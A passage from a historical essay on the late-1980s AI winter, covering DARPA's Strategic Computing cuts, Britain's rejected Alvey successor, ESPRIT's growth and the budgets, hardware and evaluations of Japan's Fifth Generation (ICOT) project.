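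Neither company had a breakthrough in the first phase, but both got their contracts renewed in 1986, during the deficit cuts. DARPA's manager asked for $5.4 million to fund Teknowledge for two more years. At $2.7 million a year, that would have been almost a fifth of the company's 1988 revenue.

Schwartz met the contractors one by one in a hotel dining hall and gave each no more than 15 minutes to justify their funding. Richard Fikes, who led the work at IntelliCorp, called it Kafkaesque. Schwartz let the contracts run, but he told both companies that they could not count on full funding for the remaining time and would get no more after the contracts ended. They had to deliver whatever they had by the end of fiscal year 1990.

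Teknowledge's tool, ABE, came late and did less than the company had promised. It was supposed to let very different programs work together on any computer, which was too ambitious for a research group with little experience of software on that scale. ABE was written in Lisp, but General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, insisted on C. Teknowledge could not use money from its second DARPA contract to translate ABE, so it had to pay for the translation itself. The move away from Lisp hurt a DARPA contractor, though DARPA did not give it as a reason for the cuts.

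IntelliCorp added some useful features to its commercial shell, KEE, but never combined them into a general tool. Fikes left for Stanford in October 1987 in search of steadier funding, and the project lost its direction.

More money would probably not have saved either project. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran the work at Teknowledge and had good reason to blame the cuts, wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the day "had no hope" of producing robust, general intelligence. In 1987 he had already described the programme's goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original number.

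### What DARPA kept

DARPA continued to fund new AI work in 1988, although popular accounts of the AI winter often say that it cancelled all new spending on AI that year. Expert systems alone received $5.2 million, more than in 1986. Schwartz also started new programmes in brain-inspired networks, in machine learning, and in computational logic, which included benchmarks for measuring progress in AI. DARPA's AI budget was reduced to just under $31 million in 1989, but this was still about twice the $14 million a year it had been spending before Strategic Computing, though the earlier figure may not include robotics.

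The cuts were still severe. AI and robotics lost about a third of their budget in two years, and Schwartz ended the self-driving land vehicle, one of the three applications DARPA had used to win Congress's support for the programme. DARPA then quietly dropped the name Strategic Computing. A 1989 internal plan for a second phase moved machine intelligence under software, but DARPA never released it. When Fields, by then the agency's director, testified on the budget in March 1990, he did not mention the programme by name. Parallel machines for scientific calculation had become the priority. By DARPA's own accounts, the programme had spent almost exactly $1 billion by 1993.

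### Britain refuses a second Alvey

According to *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987), the five-year Alvey Programme was due to end in June 1988. Its managers began to campaign for a successor in February 1986, with a committee led by the industrialist Sir Austin Bide. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a thesis based largely on interviews with the people involved, gives the fullest account of the campaign. The committee reported in November 1986 and asked for a five-year programme worth £1 billion, with £425 million from the government, more than twice the public share of Alvey. About £300 million of the government money was for research, including knowledge-based systems, and £125 million was for applications.

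Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, was sympathetic to the plan. Two of the officials concerned told Ringrose that by April 1987 he had approved the applications part in full and a reduced sum for research, and was waiting until after the general election to ask Margaret Thatcher. The Conservatives won in June, but Pattie lost his post. The new trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, wanted the government to stop subsidising industrial research, and he rejected the plan in a White Paper in January 1988. His department offered £29 million over three years, and the research council for science and engineering added £55 million, for a total of about a fifth of what the committee had requested.

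Lord Young mainly argued that Britain had already agreed to support the second phase of ESPRIT, which was going to cost his department £200 million. Under a new Treasury rule, the responsible ministry paid the British share of European research from its own budget, so growth in ESPRIT left less for research at home. Alastair Macdonald, a senior official in the department, summed up the ministers' view as "IT has had its turn".

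Ringrose argues that officials designed the £1 billion plan largely to protect their own jobs and budgets. This is plausible, since several of Alvey's managers sat on the committee, and Bide said that the members had made up their minds before they began. She probably exaggerates how far the ministry was already retreating from the field. She notes that its spending on information technology research was expected to fall from £35.7 million in 1984/85 to £14.9 million in 1986/87, but her table lists Alvey spending separately, and that rises by £23 million over the same two years.

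None of the reasons she reports for the refusal concerns expert systems or Lisp machines. But AI did lose its separate place. Alvey had a section for "intelligent knowledge based systems", while the main programme that followed covered devices, systems architecture and systems engineering, with computer vision and speech under architecture. Hansard's *Alvey Programme* records that the later programme started in mid-1988.

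Some members of Parliament were unhappy that ESPRIT had replaced Alvey. In April 1988 Jeremy Bray complained that the change had left a "void" in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). In July 1989 the chairman of the Commons trade and industry committee was still complaining that Bide's report had received no response (Hansard, 1989).

### ESPRIT grows and MCC turns to shorter projects

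The British government had also tried hard to keep ESPRIT small. Thatcher held up the Community's whole research budget for months, and many ESPRIT teams broke up or sat idle while they waited. The Commission had asked for ECU 2.2 billion for the second phase and settled for 1.6 billion. (The ECU was the Community's unit of account, worth about 66 pence at the time.)

This was still a large increase. The first phase was to cost ECU 1.5 billion over five years, of which the Community paid half, according to a minister in Hansard (1984). For the second phase, the Community contributed ECU 1.6 billion over five years, which companies and other partners matched (Hansard, 1988). Community funding therefore more than doubled, from about ECU 150 million a year to 320 million. It rose again in the third phase, to about ECU 380 million a year, based on the ECU 1,338 million over three and a half years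 listed in CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)*. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which was far too low to account for the first increase.

Governments had been told that ESPRIT was working. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988) cites an independent review board's finding that the programme was progressing faster than expected and had brought companies and researchers together across borders. Cross-border collaboration was easier to achieve than a general expert system.

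AI seems to have become less prominent as ESPRIT grew. One of the first phase's five areas was the move from data processing to "knowledge processing systems", a phrase ICOT had used for its own goal. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* describes this move as the key to the next computer generation. For the second phase, CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* names AI only under basic research, beside subjects such as molecular electronics. The three main areas were microelectronics, information processing systems and applications. Some AI work probably continued under the last two, so the change of headings does not prove AI lost funding.

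MCC depended on its member companies, which in the late 1980s pushed it away from long-range research and towards results they could use sooner. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, was very long-range because it aimed to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, but the companies kept it going at MCC until the mid-1990s, when it became a separate firm.

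## What happened to ICOT while the AI market fell

ICOT's budget grew while the Western market for Lisp machines collapsed and DARPA cut its AI research. The budget fell only in 1992, after the ten years MITI had planned. By then ICOT had built parallel machines that reached the lower end of its speed target. At the end of 1993, however, an ordinary workstation could run ICOT's language several times as fast as a single processor in those machines.

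### Budget and staff

Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist on the project, published its spending by stage in March 1993, and Kahaner (1993) reported the figures to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. MITI paid the whole amount. The figures for the last two years come from Uchida (1994), *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*. Japanese fiscal years begin in April.

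| Fiscal years | ICOT budget, billion yen | Average per year | Events in the West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982–84 | about 8 | 2.7 | Britain and the United States start their programmes |
| 1985–88 | about 22 | 5.5 | Symbolics begins to lose money; LMI goes bankrupt; DARPA begins to cut AI |
| 1989–91 | about 21 | 7.0 | Xerox and Texas Instruments give up Lisp machines |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Symbolics files for bankruptcy |
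| 1993–94 (follow-on) | 2.6 | 1.3 | Strategic Computing ends |

A lasting cut would show in these totals, though one year of low funding might not. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the planners worked out each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on results. MITI therefore had to decide on the final stage in about 1988, after LMI had gone bankrupt and DARPA had begun to cut AI funding, and it raised the yearly budget by more than a quarter.

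One possible sign of a squeeze on ICOT's budget is that it received less than reported for the final stage. When MITI approved that stage, Tech Monitor reported that the ministry would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992, or roughly 30 billion yen at the time. ICOT received about 21 billion yen in the three years to March 1992. MITI may have paid less than it intended, or the report may have been wrong.

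The whole project also cost far less than Western readers had heard at the start. Garvey reports a plan of $500 million, which would have bought about 125 billion yen in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of 54.15 billion yen, less than half that amount. The gap is smaller in dollars, $416.54 million against $500 million, because the yen had almost doubled in value since 1982. The planners may also have been counting on money from companies. The AI winter cannot explain the difference, because ICOT spent least in its first three years, when AI was booming in the West.

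ICOT's funding fell from 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991 to 3.6 billion in 1992 because the project was winding down. The original plan ended in March 1992, but halfway through the final stage the planners added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the prototype, and the 3.6 billion was extra money for that year. ICOT's own staff fell from 90 to 60 by October 1992 and to 40 by the following April, while the number of people working for it at other companies fell from 500 to 50. Uchida explains that many researchers had been at ICOT for four or five years, longer than their employers normally lent people out. About 30 people from the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

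The follow-on project is better evidence of disappointment. It ran for two years on less than a fifth of the 1991 budget, and ICOT had to drop most of its more than 50 research topics. MITI would probably have paid for more if it had been delighted with the results. Uchida reports that a MITI committee rated the work highly as research but thought it too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. The committee was judging ICOT's results, and MITI did not turn away from AI in general. It was already starting another programme, Real World Computing, which the Office of Naval Research Asian Office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1993) describes as focused on massively parallel computers, with AI among its subjects.

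### What ICOT built

ICOT began with a sequential machine, the PSI, which was much like a Lisp machine for logic programming. It was a workstation with a single processor designed to run an extended version of Prolog, and ICOT wrote its operating system entirely in that language. The first model's processor took up more than ten circuit boards, and the second model's took up three.

Prolog turned out to be poorly suited to parallel machines. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back to its last choice and tries another rule. This is awkward if other processors have already started working from that choice. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, therefore designed a simpler language called GHC, drawing on earlier work in Britain and Israel. Each rule in GHC includes a test, and the computer picks one rule whose test succeeds and never reverses that choice.

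The drawback was that a GHC program does not search for alternatives by itself. A Prolog program that has found one of Cara's grandparents can go back and look for the others, but in GHC the programmer has to write that search into the program. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on GHC, which moved it some way from the original idea of stating facts and leaving the rest to the computer. Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the project's most important achievement, because it let one group build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it.

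The software included an operating system, PIMOS, which divided work among many processors and helped programmers see which were idle. ICOT finished the first version, about 44,000 lines of KL1, roughly half a year after its first experimental parallel machine was ready.

The final hardware was the parallel inference machine (PIM), which ICOT and the computer makers built in five models. The fullest official account of its performance is *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), the final evaluation report of a government committee, the 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会. The largest model, PIM/p, had 512 processors and peaked at 156 million logical inferences per second. PIM/m reached 153 million with only 256 processors. The committee put this at about 100 times the speed of a large mainframe and called it the fastest in the world.

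ICOT's planners had called for a prototype with about a thousand processors and a speed of between 100 million and a billion inferences per second. The committee used only the lower speed and concluded that the machines had comfortably beaten it, but the machines reached only about 15% of the higher speed. ICOT's five models together had more than a thousand processors, but no single model did.

Peak speeds are a poor measure of useful work, and ICOT's results with real programs are more impressive. One of these programs, MGTP, proves mathematical theorems. Theorem provers are hard to run in parallel because nobody can predict which branches of the search will grow, so the work has to move between processors during the run. MGTP ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. It also settled some open problems about quasigroups, which correspond to square tables in which each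 symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. The committee says MGTP was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier provers on workstations, but credits part of this to better algorithms, which would have helped on any computer.

ICOT also wrote a program that simulates the logic of a new chip. It ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and took about three person-months to write. The committee estimated that conventional parallel programming would have taken more than ten times as long. Another program, HELIC-II, compared a criminal case with both the penal code and earlier judgments and listed the verdicts a court might reach. Its first reasoning module needed only about 4,500 lines of code.

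The project did not deliver the speech and image processing its planners had listed among its research subjects. The committee explains that researchers found they would need an enormous, well-organised store of background knowledge to treat speech and pictures as more than numerical data. McCarthy had warned of much the same problem in 1984. From the middle stage onwards, the researchers concentrated on written language and ways of representing knowledge, and they never built a working interface. People outside Japan do not seem to have heard about this, because Tech Monitor, reporting on the final stage, still promised a machine that could interpret human speech and run 500 times as fast as the best mainframes.

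### Ordinary computers catch up

ICOT's hardware faced the same competition as the Lisp machines. All of ICOT's major software ran on PIMs, which few people outside the project had. Uchida calls this an obvious obstacle to spreading the technology. The main task of the follow-on project was therefore to make KL1 run on ordinary Unix computers. The resulting system, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into C, the language the American expert-system companies had turned to several years earlier.

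KLIC also allows a rough comparison of the hardware. Uchida gives its speed on two ordinary workstations, as of the first release in November 1993:

| Computer | Processors | Million inferences per second | Per processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIM/p | 512 | 156 | 0.3 |
| PIM/m | 256 | 153 | 0.6 |
| Sun workstation with KLIC | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DEC workstation with KLIC | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A single processor in an ordinary workstation was thus about three to twelve times as fast as one in a PIM. By these figures, 42 DEC workstations would have matched all of PIM/p. The real number would have been higher, because computers lose time when they exchange data, and the version of KLIC in the table did not have to coordinate several processors. The test programs may also have differed. But the gap is large, and anyone could buy the workstations.

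Stevens (1992) had reached the same conclusion in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, before KLIC existed. Stevens worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which had run joint projects with ICOT. He said special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based systems no performance advantage, and he advised Japan to write its research software for general-purpose machines and leave the hardware to industry.

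Wolfgang Bibel, a German AI researcher, was less sure. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he wrote that he would be extremely surprised if specialised circuits made no difference to a logic language. He also saw that general-purpose machines improved so much while engineers were building a specialised one that they might cancel out its advantage. These views are compatible because specialised circuits can speed up a given generation of chips and still be a bad investment if they arrive a generation late.

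Competition from cheaper workstations hurt ICOT differently from Symbolics. ICOT did not depend on sales, so the competition could not bankrupt it, but it gave people less reason to adopt software tied to ICOT's machines. KLIC removed that obstacle, though rather late. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files of ICOT's free software, and dozens of universities were using KLIC to teach parallel programming. These numbers were respectable for a research language but tiny for a project meant to start a new generation of computers. The follow-on project ended in March 1995, when ICOT's research centre was due to close. Two of the PIMs went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

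### The verdicts of June 1992

ICOT presented its finished prototype at an international conference in Tokyo in the first week of June 1992. On 5 June, The New York Times ran a story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation" (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The story described a $400 million effort that was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and produced nothing that Japan's computer industry wanted. It treated MITI's offer of free software as a sign that the results were worth little. Fuchi, ICOT's director, said that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

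The newspaper attributed the failure to the computer industry's move in a different direction from the one MITI chose in 1982. It did not cite the slump in AI. It was probably referring in part to the spread of cheap general-purpose computers, which had also ruined the Lisp machine makers. If so, the same change hurt both ICOT and the Lisp machine makers, and the AI winter itself did little to damage ICOT's standing.

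Two days before the story appeared, ICOT had held a closed workshop at which foreign scientists evaluated the project. Their reports are much kinder than the story, but the scientists were hardly neutral. *Preface* (Uchida and Fuchi, 1992) says that ICOT asked overseas researchers who had collaborated with it for their opinions, and ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) adds that the organisers wanted to thank them. One of those invited was Ehud Shapiro, whose programming language had influenced GHC. His *Report* (1992) compares the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One speaker after another praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT alive.

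Shapiro thought the speakers might still be right, since as far as he knew they had not coordinated their remarks. They especially praised GHC and PIMOS. Most of those who praised the software also said that the hardware would matter less in the long run, and some called the investment in it a mistake. Because the speakers were friendly to ICOT, their criticism deserves more weight than their praise, and it agrees with the speeds that ICOT measured later.

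The visitors also acknowledged that the results had found little use. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire wrote that the project's scientific success was beyond dispute. He had been the founding head of a similar European laboratory and admitted that he had much in common with ICOT. But he also wanted ICOT to prove itself on an everyday problem, and suggested a payroll program. Bibel judged the project's economic impact to be "probably close to zero", though he expected it to grow and thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research.

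Bibel made the main argument in ICOT's defence, which was that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. He thought people who had once feared a technological war called the project a failure when their fears did not come true. The Western coverage of 1983 supports him, but his defence is incomplete because speech and image processing were in the plan, and the planners themselves had published some of the grandest hopes.

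Stevens blamed a confusion between basic research and product development. He wrote that Americans judged the project as both, and would have considered it a success if it had solved a hard problem in AI or if a company had committed to products. He suspected that many critics did not know the project's goals, and he was unsure himself whether Japan had wanted product prototypes. Garvey is sure that it had not, and describes the project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and the profit motive. He connects its later reputation to a shift from public to private research, first in America and then elsewhere.

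The companies that lent engineers to ICOT seem to have hoped for something they could sell. In his evaluation, Feigenbaum agrees that the machines reached the planned speed and calls KL1 an excellent system for parallel logic programming. But ICOT demonstrated its applications without putting any of them into use, and it worked only in a language outside the mainstream, which he says disenchanted the Japanese computer makers. His assessment carries some weight because he had done more than anyone to present the project as a threat, and admitting that it produced nothing customers wanted meant admitting that the threat had not materialised.

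The newspaper was therefore right about industry, since MITI's own committee agreed that the results were far from ready for the market. It was less fair about the goals, because ICOT had met the lower end of its speed target and written working parallel software. Strategic Computing cost more than twice as much and did no better by the same standard, but DARPA quietly dropped the programme's name, while ICOT held an international conference to close its project.

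### Expert systems in Japanese industry

ICOT's budget shows only what MITI thought of AI. The best evidence of what Japanese companies thought comes from an American panel that Feigenbaum led. The panel visited 19 sites in March 1992, with funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*).

Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* summarises a study that found no collapse in Japan. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan had as many expert systems in use as the United States, of similar quality, and the number was growing faster. The United States still led in basic research, but Japanese companies were better at connecting expert systems to their other software, which had given American buyers so much trouble. Large Japanese computer makers such as Hitachi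 and Fujitsu sold and supported the technology themselves, so customers did not need to deal with small specialist firms.

One example was Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses. It learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority stake in a small AI company, and invested about $3.5 million in using the technology to make its manufacturing more efficient. It estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year.

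There are reasons to discount some of this. Feigenbaum was not a neutral judge of expert systems. Nineteen sites are a small sample, and a panel on expert systems would naturally visit places that used them. The panel also sent its draft to its Japanese hosts for review. Feigenbaum told an American audience that the use of expert systems in the United States was "good but getting worse", which is hard to reconcile with the growth in vendors' revenue that the Commerce Department reported.

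Japanese sources are more cautious. Yuji Yamadori was a director of the computing centre that had drawn up the original plan. In the summary that Kahaner relayed, he wrote that many companies had tried expert systems, but some people doubted AI would spread further because nobody had established good methods for building such systems. He may have been describing the mid-1980s, since he gives these doubts as the reason for an AI centre that ICOT helped to found in 1986. The government committee recalled that when the project began, Japanese companies had put great effort into products such as machine translation, expecting practical systems fairly soon. The companies learned that the systems worked only in restricted fields.

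Japanese companies ran into some of the same technical limits as American ones. The difference was probably in who sold the systems. Hitachi and Fujitsu could sell expert systems as an extra service to customers who already bought their computers, while Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had little else to sell.
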